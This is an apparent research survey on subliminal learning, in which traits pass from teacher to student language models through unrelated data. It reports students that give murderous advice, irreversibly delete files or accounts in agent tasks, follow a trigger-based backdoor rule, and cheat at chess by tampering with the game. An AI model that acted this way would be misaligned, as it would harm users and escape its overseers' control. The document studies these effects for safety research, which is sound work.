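Tang and colleagues looked for word bias in text unrelated to animals. Their students are base models, which continue text instead of answering questions, so the researchers replaced the usual question with an unfinished sentence such as "My favorite animal is the" and scored the probability that the animal's name comes next. For comparison, they measured the same probability after 20 unrelated openings, including "Two plus two is" and "The capital of France is".

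When teacher and student were the same model, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 29 to 47 percentage points on the preference sentences, depending on the animal. The combined probability of nine other animals fell by one or two points. After the unrelated openings, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 1.8 points on average, and that of the other nine barely changed.

These students haven't become more likely to name animals in general, and they don't name the teacher's animal everywhere. But the check is only weak evidence against a word bias, which would also have little visible effect after "Two plus two is". If the probability of "dog" rises from 1% to 41% on the preference sentences, its odds are multiplied by 69. The same factor would raise its probability in the arithmetic sentence from 0.001% to only 0.07%.

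The measured gain of 1.8 points is much larger than that. A constant word bias isn't enough to explain it unless "dog" was already surprisingly likely in these places. The students may have acquired a broader tendency towards dogs that also affects unrelated text, or a few badly damaged students may have raised the average across the 30 training recipes. A reversed sentence such as "The animal I like least is the" would be more informative, because an animal's name belongs at the end.

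### Direct and everyday questions

Direct questions can also miss a trait the student has acquired. Feng and colleagues asked their students each of the 50 favourite-animal questions 20 times. They also gave them everyday prompts, such as "Tell me a short story." and "Explain how a computer works.", and counted how many answers to these mentioned the teacher's animal.

When asked for their favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model itself, yet they mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Judged only by the direct questions, these students would seem to have learned nothing, so Feng and colleagues recommend measuring both direct and everyday answers.

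They also used a third measure, in which the student gets an animal question and the start of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the". The score is the probability that the animal comes next, averaged over eight templates. Such openings make "Qwen" an unlikely answer. The score rises earlier in training than the share of sampled answers that name the animal, and it can show a shift in students that never name the animal when they answer freely.

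Something similar may explain some of Qwen's invalid answers to the animal questions in the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues. Their judge put these answers in a category for replies that neither answer nor refuse cleanly, including replies that express the trait outside the requested format. Some of these answers may therefore be evidence of transfer.

In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, students also mentioned the teacher's animal unprompted. A filter removed about a quarter of the continuations written by students of animal-loving teachers, mostly for references to the teacher's animal, compared with about 4% for control students. The first share rose during training. But these students had also learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal words, so this is weak evidence about students trained on numbers.

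Unprompted mentions of owls show that a change reaches beyond questions about favourite animals, but they don't necessarily show a preference. Someone who loves owls doesn't normally bring them up when explaining how a computer works, so a general shift towards owls fits such mentions better.

The usual system prompt tells the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal. A teacher that mentions owls everywhere is following that instruction, and a student that does the same has acquired the trait as the experimenters defined it. Researchers who want to study a preference on its own should leave that sentence out of the prompt.

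Open questions can also reveal traits that no single word expresses. Blank and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher prompted to be a pirate and from another prompted to love haiku. When asked to describe a typical day, the reference model listed answering questions and learning, while the pirate student replied "Arrr, plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing." The haiku student described a river in three short lines of verse, which a higher probability of one word wouldn't explain. These are selected examples, and the judge that scored such answers could accept either typical vocabulary or a change in tone.

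### Harmful answers to open questions

Cloud and colleagues found the same kind of broad change with a more worrying trait, misalignment. Their teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers trained a student only on the replies that reached the correct answer and whose reasoning showed no misalignment.

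The student trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning gave misaligned answers to free-form questions, while students trained on aligned teachers' reasoning did not. One harmful answer suggested murdering a man in his sleep, which Live Science used for its headline. Misalignment also passed to students through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

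The comparison with aligned teachers matters because fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the data are harmless.

A bias toward particular words is a much less plausible explanation here than it is for owls. Harmful advice about a marriage and harmful advice about money have few distinctive words in common, so no single token could produce both. A few unusual tokens at the start of an answer might be enough to lead the student to the rest, but those tokens would differ from question to question.

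Leakage is still a concern, especially when the carrier is ordinary advice. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned teachers answered 240 broad prompts five times each, and the students trained on answers that a judge had scored at least 60 for both coherence and alignment. An answer that barely passes may still contain mildly bad advice, which a student could learn from directly. This is less likely with correct maths solutions.

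If leakage isn't the cause, the harmful answers could come from a general shift towards a malicious persona or from a disposition to do harm. Free-form questions can't easily separate the two, because a model can recommend murder in conversation and still do assigned tasks honestly.

### Scoring the answers

How researchers count answers can change the result considerably. An exact match for "owl" rejects "Owls" and "The owl". Feng and colleagues accept the singular or plural as a whole word anywhere in the answer, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also accepts synonyms. Searching for the letters alone produces false matches, since "cat" also appears in "category" and "scatter". A list of synonyms can create an apparent effect if researchers extend it after reading the owl student's answers, so they should finalize the list before reading those answers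 and use it for the control student too.

Refusals and off-topic replies need separate counts. Reporting only the owl's share of valid answers leaves these replies out, and if the students most affected by the training are also the most likely to give an invalid answer such as "Qwen", that removes the cases of most interest.

Broken text can also inflate scores, because a student that repeats "owl" endlessly would get a perfect score on the favourite-animal questions. For the number experiments, Feng and colleagues excluded any learning rate at which fewer than 90% of a student's open-ended answers were prose. Tang and colleagues instead measured how well students still predicted ordinary text. In one experiment with 20 passes through the data, the predictions of students that acquired the trait had worsened by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, which means they gave the correct next token about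 2.7 to 55 times less probability, on a geometric average. The control students' predictions had worsened less, so damage to the model could account for part of the difference between the two groups' answers.

Low starting rates can make small changes look enormous when results are reported as log-odds ratios, as Van der Weijden and colleagues do. Their rise in "Trump" from 0.06% to 78% is huge on any scale, with a log-odds ratio of about 8.6, or an odds ratio in the thousands. But a rise from 0.06% to 1% would give an odds ratio of about 17, the same as a rise from 30% to 88%. The starting rate is also hard to measure precisely. 0.06% of 5,000 answers is three answers, and one more or fewer would change the odds ratio by a quarter or more.

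Odds ratios are still the right scale for testing a word bias, but percentage points are better for describing how much the student's behaviour has changed. Publishing the raw counts for both students, including refusals and invalid replies, would let readers calculate either.

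## Tests that make the student choose and act

A student can say "owl" without giving anything up. A harder test requires the student to give something up for the trait, to show the trait only under a certain condition, or to decide for itself what to do in a task with many steps. Experimenters can also write these tests so that no particular word goes with the trait. If two options are labeled A and B in random order, a higher probability of saying "owl", or even "A", will not on average make the student more likely to choose the option that matches the trait.

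Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which people show through their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles a model endorses with its decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those decisions were still hypothetical, since a model told that it controls a runaway trolley has little reason to believe it. Their own experiments avoided this problem by making models do the tasks they chose. The objection also applies to the benchmark used in the largest study of choices in distilled students.

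### Choosing between people and targets

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts a model in charge of an operation such as a farm or a delivery fleet and has it choose between two plans. One plan meets the operation's target but harms some people, while the other spares them but misses the target. The scenarios add pressure to choose the harmful plan, since the harm is small and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and missing the target may get the model shut down. In a parallel control set, the harm falls on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture instead of people.

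Harm avoidance is the share of human-harm scenarios in which the model avoids harming people. Control pragmatism is the share of control scenarios in which it meets the target even though that means damaging furniture. A model that always chose the cautious plan would score 100% on harm avoidance and 0% on control pragmatism. When Simhi and colleagues asked models which plan was more harmful, their ratings broadly matched people's, so a low harm-avoidance score doesn't mean the model failed to notice the harm.

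Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used the benchmark on students whose training data was unrelated to safety. They made two teachers from one model, Qwen3-32B, by training them to finish the same 22 sentences in opposite ways. For the sentence beginning "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I", the harm-avoiding teacher learned to say that it holds the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to say that it treats two percent as low enough. During this training, they also pushed each teacher's activations towards the opposite ending, so that it had to learn its own ending despite the push.

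They chose this design because the training format had skewed the results of a pilot. In the pilot, a teacher trained to agree or disagree with short personality statements picked the harmful plan in 74% of scenarios, up from 47% for the original model. A control teacher trained in the same format on statements unrelated to safety or personality picked it in 65%, so about two thirds of the increase came from the format. In the main experiment, a control teacher learned 22 neutral sentences, about things like metres and feet, and stayed close to the original model, with 49% harm avoidance compared with the original's 51%. Harm avoidance was 25% for the harm-accepting teacher and 56% for the harm-avoiding one.

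The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once and trained students on one correct written answer to each. Two of the students, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, came from other companies, and the third, Qwen2.5-7B, is an older model related to the teacher. Each cell below gives harm avoidance and then control pragmatism, in percent.

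| Student | Before training | From the original teacher | From the harm-accepting teacher | From the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 94 | 46 / 89 | 31 / 95 | 59 / 85 |
| Ministral-8B | 14 / 98 | 25 / 96 | 19 / 97 | 34 / 93 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24 / 95 | 45 / 86 | 28 / 93 | 52 / 82 |

Harm avoidance differed by 15 to 28 points between students of the two opposite teachers. When Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen and Granite students with two more seeds, the gap stayed between 17 and 28 points. Accuracy on unseen science questions was about the same for both teachers' students.

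No student of the harm-accepting teacher became significantly more willing to accept harm than it was before training, and Ministral-8B became less willing. Qwen3-32B is more cautious than any of the three students were at first, so training on its ordinary answers made them more cautious. Students trained on the harm-accepting version's answers mostly lacked that gain. Comparing the Granite student only with its untrained version (28% against 24%) would therefore miss the effect of the teacher's harm acceptance.

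It's less clear that the trait has much to do with people. The harm-avoiding students also gave up the target more often to save furniture. Their odds of giving it up were higher than the harm-accepting students' by factors of 3.2, 2.2 and 2.7 in the three models when people were at risk, and by 3.4, 2.3 and 2.9 when only objects were. These factors are calculated from the published scores, and those for objects are rough because students so rarely protect furniture. Still, the two sets are close enough that a constant push towards the cautious plan would explain both, much as a constant $b$ could raise the odds of "owl" everywhere. A specific concern for people should have raised the first set and left the second near 1. The two teachers differ in the same broad way, by factors of 3.9 and 6.7, so the students may have accurately copied a trait that was never specifically about people.

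The labels were random and the students wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so this push is not a word bias. In one scenario, faster routes would halve delivery times at a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The harm-accepting teacher's student pointed out that leading organisations had already adopted such routes, and chose them. The other student cited a duty to minimise harm and did not choose them. This is a single selected example, and a model's written reasons need not be what produced its choice.

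This also happens when the teacher writes nothing. In an on-policy version, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B wrote their own answers to the same questions, and a teacher supplied only the probabilities it assigned to their words. Averaged over three seeds, harm avoidance was 28% for the Qwen student scored by the harm-accepting teacher and 36% for the one scored by the harm-avoiding teacher. For Granite, it was 33% and 43%. The gap was significant in every seed when students reasoned before answering. In the Qwen students, it came almost entirely from the harm-accepting teacher, since the harm-avoiding teacher's scores had about the same effect as the original model's. The loss used only words the student had written in answers to science questions, so the teacher couldn't pass on a raised probability for an unwritten word, as it could in the on-policy experiments with bears. But the gaps are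 smaller than when the teacher wrote the answers, and Tang and Yen tried only one training setting, under which Granite got worse at the science questions.

A second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, had much less influence:

| Student | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting Mistral teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding Mistral teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 44% |
| Ministral-8B | 10% | 16% |
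| Granite-4.1-8B | 30% | 31% |

The Mistral teachers differed by 27 points, close to the 31 points between the Qwen teachers, so a weak trait in the teacher doesn't explain this. Family resemblance doesn't explain it either, at least not simply, because Ministral-8B comes from the same company as the Mistral teachers and still moved less than Qwen2.5-7B did. Tang and Yen didn't isolate the cause.

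### Whether a narrow change counts against a disposition

The students' behaviour didn't shift on every test. On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, neither teacher's students consistently complied more than the other's. In Ministral-8B, the harm-accepting teacher's student complied with more HarmBench requests than the other teacher's student (39% against 29.5%), but in Qwen2.5-7B it complied with slightly fewer (20.5% against 22%).

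By Schwitzgebel's standard, concern for people would include a reluctance to help hurt them, so these results count against saying that the harm-avoiding students acquired a concern for human welfare. The results are compatible with a narrower disposition, because the teachers hadn't changed on these benchmarks either. A student that had started helping with harmful requests would have acquired something its teacher lacked. The original Qwen teacher complied with 4.5% of HarmBench requests, the harm-accepting one with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding one with 5%, differences well within chance.

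The narrowness of the effect also makes a shift towards a villainous persona less likely, since a villain should do badly on both kinds of test. The teachers seem to have passed on a readiness, or reluctance, to accept damage in order to reach a target. This also doesn't appear to be a learned answer to one type of question, because the teachers trained on unfinished sentences and the students on science answers, and neither training set included choices between two management plans.

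It would help to know whether the students' choices depend on the share of people a plan would hurt. Simhi and colleagues found that every model they tested avoided harm more often when a plan hurt 15% of people than when it hurt 5%. A student with a real disposition should keep that sensitivity even as its overall rate of harm avoidance changes. The two-option format is also a limitation, because a manager who cared about pedestrians might look for a third plan.

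Tang and Yen's one test with a different format is PropensityBench, in which the permitted tool keeps failing and the model can switch to another whose harmful effects are described in the prompt. The Qwen student trained on the harm-accepting teacher called the harmful tool in 11% of scenarios, and the one trained on the harm-avoiding teacher did so in 4%. Most of that gap arises because the second student called any tool less often (17% of scenarios against 37%). Among scenarios with a tool call, the rates were 31% and 26%. The Granite students differed by 7 points, but that gap nearly disappears if unfinished scenarios are counted as failures instead of as safe. These results are in the same direction as those from ManagerBench but add little to them.

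### Actions that take effect

Choices in ManagerBench have no consequences. By contrast, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave their students tools that could change or destroy files and accounts in a simulated system.

The teacher was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. It then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks like recording test results. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", and the student, a fresh copy of Llama, trained on the rest. The student was tested on ambiguous tasks. For example, an account shows unusual login activity, and the student can suspend it, flag it for review or terminate it.

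When the student had to commit to a plan at once, its first real action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Some of that increase came from learning to write short, decisive plans. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Another control teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool swapped for a reversible one, and its student reached 6.9%.

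Dang and colleagues then let the students make up to eight tool calls that took effect, so they could look things up before acting. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of its episodes, compared with 6% for the untrained model and 11% for the student of the reversible-tool teacher. This is the better test because a student that had only learned to act hastily could now check before acting.

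The students mostly obeyed explicit bans. When the prompt forbade destruction, they destroyed something in 0–3% of trials in nearly every condition, though the rate reached 14% in one. These results are consistent with a disposition that operates when instructions leave the student a choice, but also with a constant push towards destructive tools that is too weak to overcome a clear ban. The published rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

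The gap between the student and the untrained model also depended heavily on the number of harmless alternatives. With only one, the untrained model chose destruction 77% of the time and the student 83%, a gap of 6 points. With five, the gap was 41 points. A forced choice between two actions would have missed most of the effect, even though it looks like the cleanest design.

The filter is the weak point. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the seed, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. Whole kinds of task disappeared from the student's data, so the student may have learned something from the selection itself. Dang and colleagues found that transfer persisted in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most plans, so heavy selection can't be the whole explanation.

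They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Llama teacher's plans. It chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2%, but the three seeds gave 35%, 4% and 37%. Both control students were Llama models. In Llama, training on a harmless teacher's plans had already added 15 points, so Qwen's 9-point rise could easily be the same side effect. The difference was larger in a companion experiment with shell commands, where the teacher always used one particular command to fix file permissions. The Qwen student never used that command first before training, and did so 45% of the time afterward. That test had only 20 tasks and also lacked a Qwen control. Tang and Yen's evidence for transfer across model families is stronger, because their opposite teachers produced data in the same way and each student serves as a control for the other.

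### A rule with a trigger

A trait that appears only under some condition gives the student more to learn, and early attempts to transfer one failed. The forum post *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* describes a Llama teacher trained to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango", a kind of hidden rule called a backdoor. Students were trained on the teacher's answers to prompts without the trigger, with owl references filtered out. They named owls more often than control students did, whatever word began the prompt, and "mango" seemed, if anything, to lower the rate. The teacher sometimes brought up owls without the trigger, so its students may have learned that tendency instead of the rule. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited neither the rule nor the destructiveness, though the teacher had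 learned the rule rather weakly.

Dubiński and colleagues succeeded with a teacher that answers in French if the prompt gives a female name and in English otherwise. To make the teacher, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 226 prompts with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no name and English answers. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and kept the half of its replies whose probability under the teacher most exceeded their probability under the original model. That left about 90,000 lists containing no names and no French.

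The students learned from soft labels, but only over the 29 tokens that can occur in a number list, so the teacher's probabilities for French words never entered the training. Three teachers, each with its own data and student, gave these average rates of French answers:

| Prompt | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Female name from the teacher's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Female name new to the teacher | 95.1% | 20.2% |
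| Female name in a new prompt template | not reported | 17.3% |
| Male name, or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The new names show that the students didn't simply inherit a list of 226 prompts. The new template makes it less likely that the rule depends on one particular wording. Individual students ranged from 15% to 39% on the familiar names.

This is very hard to explain with a word bias, which raises the odds by the same factor for every prompt. At the end of training, the three students gave 4,800 answers to prompts with a male name or no name, and none were in French, so the true rate is probably below 0.1%. If so, the odds of French were at least 300 times higher after a familiar female name. A constant bias could produce that only if the untrained model's odds of switching to French were already hundreds of times higher for a woman than for a man.

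Dubiński and colleagues also computed how far the log-probability of a French answer exceeded that of an English one, and took the difference between prompts with female names and prompts with male names. Any constant bias cancels in this difference, which was 12 in the students and 42 in the teachers.

Conditional behaviour is good evidence against a general bias in the student's outputs, but weaker evidence about how the student produces that behaviour. It could still come from a general shift inside the model. In a further run, the teacher got its rule from the same steering vector on every prompt, and its student still answered in French only after female names. A constant shift inside a model can therefore have a conditional effect on its outputs, because later layers combine the shift with information from the prompt.

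That student learned from sampled tokens instead of soft labels, and needed 4.5 million lists. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million, and its French rate reached 17% before falling to 8.5% by the last checkpoint. Transfer also depended on which weights were trained. The main students had rank-8 adapters on the attention layers only. With rank-8 adapters on all layers, the French rate never exceeded 1%. Raising the student's rank to 32 didn't help, while rank 1 on all layers gave 3.5%. These runs are evidence against the idea that a conditional rule transfers best at a higher rank, though the settings weren't tuned separately for each rank.

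This experiment shows that a student can learn a conditional rule from numbers. Answering women in French is hardly a preference, let alone a goal, but a model that cheats only when nobody is checking would follow a rule of the same form.

### Cheating at chess

In their third experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used a task in which a model plays chess against an engine through a computer. The engine is too strong to beat fairly, so the model can win only by tampering with the game. An episode can take up to 100 steps, and the model reasons as it goes.

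The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B with a steering vector. The search for this vector repeatedly made small random changes to it, ran the steered model on the game, and moved the vector in the directions that scored best for winning and for how far the cheating went. The final teacher tried to cheat in nearly every episode and won 90.6% of its games. It then wrote 100,000 number lists, and three students learned from its probabilities for number tokens.

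| Model | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9% |
| Students of the unsteered model and of randomly steered teachers | at most 7.3% |
| Students of the cheating teacher | 58.3% (62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%) |

The control students show that neither training on number lists by itself nor training on numbers from a teacher disturbed by a random vector of equal strength made the model less restrained. Each student played only 64 episodes, so its rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but the gap is several times larger. A language model judged what counted as an attempt, and the same judge had helped select the teacher's vector. The students' win rate, which doesn't depend on a judge, was 43.2%.

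A bias towards a few words could hardly explain cheating in this test, because the student has to notice the opportunity, work out a method and carry it out over several steps. The untrained model could already do all of this, and cheated in one episode out of nine. Training on the number lists changed how often it cheated.

It is unclear whether the students acquired a goal. They may not have acquired the goal of winning, because the game gives every player that goal. They may have become more willing to break rules to get a result, or they may have picked up a habit of tampering with any environment they are in. The teacher could have either trait too, since the search rewarded both winning and cheating.

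Changing the task would help to distinguish a student that cheats in order to win from one that cheats out of habit. If the student knew that tampering was still possible but could no longer affect the result, the first kind should stop, while the second would carry on. The first kind would also have less reason to cheat against an opponent weak enough to beat fairly. If the student were told to lose, one that serves its assigned aim would play badly, and tampering to force a win would be a sign of habit or of a goal of its own. If the usual method of tampering were blocked, a student pursuing a result should look for another way. The control students need to play all of these versions too, since an odd task may change any student's behaviour.

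Adding an explicit ban on tampering, like the bans in the deletion experiment, would show whether the student breaks rules it has clearly understood. The same students could also attempt a task unrelated to chess, such as programming with a faulty automatic check. A rise in cheating there would suggest a broad readiness to cheat. If cheating rose only in chess, the trait would be about as narrow as the French rule.

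### Skills as well as tendencies

A persona or mood might explain cheating, but it can't explain how a student correctly counts the letter "e" in eleven unfamiliar words. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters, then trained students on the fine-tuned model's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, after removing anything related to counting or spelling. Student accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when both teacher and student had adapters on the attention layers only. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%.

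The test had equal numbers of questions for every answer from 0 to 10, so a student that always gave the same number would score 9%. A tendency to give larger numbers might help a model that counts too low, but warning the untrained model about undercounting in its prompt produced a negligible gain. None of the experimenters' prompts raised its score above 29.8%. The student also got 11.1% right on counts from 11 to 15, which its teacher had never practised. On these counts, the untrained model got 0.1% right and a steering vector fitted directly to the task got none.

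The skill didn't transfer to a different model. Nemotron-3-Nano scored 9.5% after training on the same kind of data, compared with 9.3% for its control, though it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

The experiment with a small random neural network, described earlier, tested something the untrained model couldn't do at all. The soft-label student explained 38% of the variance, compared with 92% for its teacher and 27% for the best straight-line formula, so it had learned part of the network's curvature. This was the best result from three random networks. On the other two, the students explained 21% and 25%, slightly less than a straight-line formula. All three students nearly always answered in the right format of four integers, which the untrained model did 3 times in 3,000. Specific information about an arbitrary function did get through the filtered text, but the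 amount varied a good deal between functions.

Because these transfers carried more than a tone or a favourite word through unrelated text, they remove one reason to doubt that a student could acquire a detailed disposition. They don't show that students in the owl experiments acquired anything so detailed.

The random network, the chess agent and the main French experiment all relied on soft labels, which a developer can normally get only from a model whose probabilities are accessible. Letter counting transferred through sampled text alone, as did the traits that Tang and Yen, and Dang and colleagues, studied in their main experiments. Without soft labels, the French rule needed 50 times as many lists, and the random function didn't transfer at all.

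The students in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments also fell well short of their teachers. A student that partly copies its teacher might have a weaker tendency on every prompt, or a strong one on some prompts and none on others. The French students always gave their most probable answer, so a rate of 23.5% means that they switched language on about a quarter of the questions and would do so on the same questions every time. The chess students' actions vary between episodes, so a rate of 58.3% could come from either pattern. Playing many episodes from each of several starting positions would show which it is.

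## Finding which part of the training signal carries the trait

A student trained on number lists from a teacher that prefers owls could pick up the trait from how often each number appears, from which numbers follow which, or from how the reply relates to the prompt. To find out which matters, researchers change or remove one of these, train a new student on the resulting data, and check whether transfer falls. Removal also leaves the student with less to learn from, so researchers should train a second student on data with the same amount of signal removed at random.

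Researchers can also run the reverse test, keeping only the suspected part. The two tests can give different results. If two parts of the lists carry the trait, either may be enough on its own, so removing only one may change little.

### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the model's output layer links certain numbers with certain animals. At each position the model computes a final activation vector $h$. The output layer has a vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the token's logit is

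$$z_v = u_v^\top h$$

The vectors have a few thousand dimensions and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. Suppose the owl prompt adds $\epsilon\,u_{\text{owl}}$ to $h$. The logit of "087" also changes, by $\epsilon\,u_{087}^\top u_{\text{owl}}$. If the two vectors are equally long and the cosine between them is 0.1, a change that raises the logit of "owl" by 5 raises that of "087" by 0.5. This multiplies the odds of "087" against a number whose vector is perpendicular to $u_{\text{owl}}$ by about 1.65, so the owl teacher writes "087" slightly more often. A student that learns to do the same moves its own $h$ towards $u_{087}$, which raises the logit of "owl". Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled.

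The shortage of dimensions guarantees some overlap between vectors, but only a little, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A strong link between an animal and a number would therefore have to come from pretraining.

Zur and colleagues looked for these links by telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves owls, asking for its favourite animal, and checking which number was the most probable answer. They then told the model that it loved that number instead. Telling it that it loved "087" moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers, and telling it that it loved "23" raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. For most animals, the linked numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training lists than in the others.

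That is suggestive, but a number in the prompt affects a model differently from a number in the training data. In a more direct test on GPT-4.1 nano, Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens evidently carry some of the preference, but the rule removed all of them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of entangled tokens.

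Later measurements make the link look weaker. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested how well the overlap between output vectors predicts the effect of a number prompt on an animal's probability. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into several tokens, a number's effect on an animal was not associated with any increase in the animal's effect on the number. One of these models showed a correlation of 0.23 when Velmurugan averaged scores per token and pooled numbers of different lengths, but it disappeared among numbers of equal length. Velmurugan trained no student models, so these results count against the prompting evidence more than against entanglement as a cause of transfer.

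Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students to match teachers' next-token probabilities on random text. The teachers had been fine-tuned to favour a single word, and the loss excluded that word. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability for the word still reached 0.49. Also excluding the 5, 20 or 100 tokens with output vectors most similar to the word's reduced this to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03. Excluding the same number of random tokens of similar frequency made no difference, although this comparison was run only once.

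Madl also tried number lists, with a favourite digit as the trait. The student's probability for the digit rose about 110-fold, to 1.7%. When Madl made the digit's output vector perpendicular to those of its neighbours, the increase disappeared, but a random change of the same size left it intact. Entanglement can therefore carry a preference through numbers. But the effect was small, and a digit is an easy case because nearly all of its closest neighbours are other numbers, which isn't true of "owl". Madl doesn't claim that entanglement is the main carrier in the usual experiment.

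### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, start from the data instead of the output layer. They look for the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens after the same text, and call these divergence tokens. With an owl teacher that wrote the reply $y$ and a cat teacher for comparison, position $t$ qualifies if

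$$\arg\max_v\, p_{\text{owl}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t \neq \arg\max_v\, p_{\text{cat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In an invented example, the reply so far is "654, 823, 5" and the model writes one digit at a time. The owl teacher gives "7" a probability of 34% and "1" 31%, while the cat teacher gives "7" 31% and "1" 34%. If both always write their most likely token, the owl teacher continues with 571 and the cat teacher with 517, so the digit after the 5 is a divergence token. Once the number is complete, both teachers give the comma a probability of 99%, so the comma is not a divergence token. The teachers' traits moved each digit's probability by only three percentage points, but this was enough to change the most likely digit because the two were nearly tied.

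When a teacher always writes its most likely token, you can't tell which of the two teachers is writing from positions where both would write the same token. The cat teacher is needed only to find the positions where they differ, and no student is trained on its output.

To test whether these positions matter, researchers give each one a weight $m_t$ of 0 or 1 in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

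A masked token stays in the text, so the student still reads it when predicting later tokens but isn't trained to produce it. Schrodi and colleagues found that 5–18% of positions were divergence tokens. Students trained only on those positions still acquired the preference, while students trained only on the other positions acquired little or none of it.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) offers a reason why so few positions are enough. It compares each token's log-probability under prompts with and without the teacher's trait. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total absolute difference in a sequence from an owl-loving teacher, and 71% in one from a teacher prompted to give malicious responses.

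Schrodi and colleagues also tested rival explanations. If particular numbers encoded the preference, the preference should survive shuffling them. If entangled numbers carried it, removing those numbers should weaken transfer. If thousands of random samples gradually revealed the teacher's full probabilities, transfer should weaken when the teacher always writes its most likely token. They conclude that transfer requires neither entanglement across the whole vocabulary nor a leak of the teacher's probabilities through random sampling.

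The two accounts can be reconciled. Divergence tokens locate the signal in the data, while entanglement is a proposed explanation for why learning a number should change how likely the model is to name an animal. An entangled number could be the token chosen when several are almost equally likely. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence for both accounts in the same model, where the trait is a habit of picking a particular answer letter. Masking divergence tokens reduced the shift to about a quarter of its original size, which was within noise, and the overlap between tokens predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

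Training a single early layer of the student was enough to transfer the trait in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments. This doesn't rule out a link in the output layer, because changing an early layer can still alter the final vector $h$.

Small changes to the data often stopped transfer. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it, even when the biased teacher did the rewording. Mixing data from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same preference usually suppressed it too. Nief and colleagues found that students acquired no preference when trained without the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is in a conversation. These results concern how easily a preference passes to a student and don't show that it is fragile once acquired.

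Finding divergence tokens requires a second teacher with a different trait, which someone checking a suspicious dataset won't normally have. Data attribution avoids this requirement by estimating how much each training example or token contributed to a model's later behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), removing the examples that data attribution picked out only sometimes worked well, and filtering by divergence tokens was more effective for most animals and models.

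### Masking words in ordinary answers

Number lists are unusual training data, so it matters whether divergence tokens also carry a trait in normal text. Tang and Yen tested this with the science and reasoning answers from their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, in which about 2% of the positions were divergence tokens. They retrained the students with those positions excluded from the loss, and trained others with an equal number of randomly chosen positions excluded. The table shows the students' harm avoidance on ManagerBench.

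| Student | Positions left out | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.0% | 23.5 |
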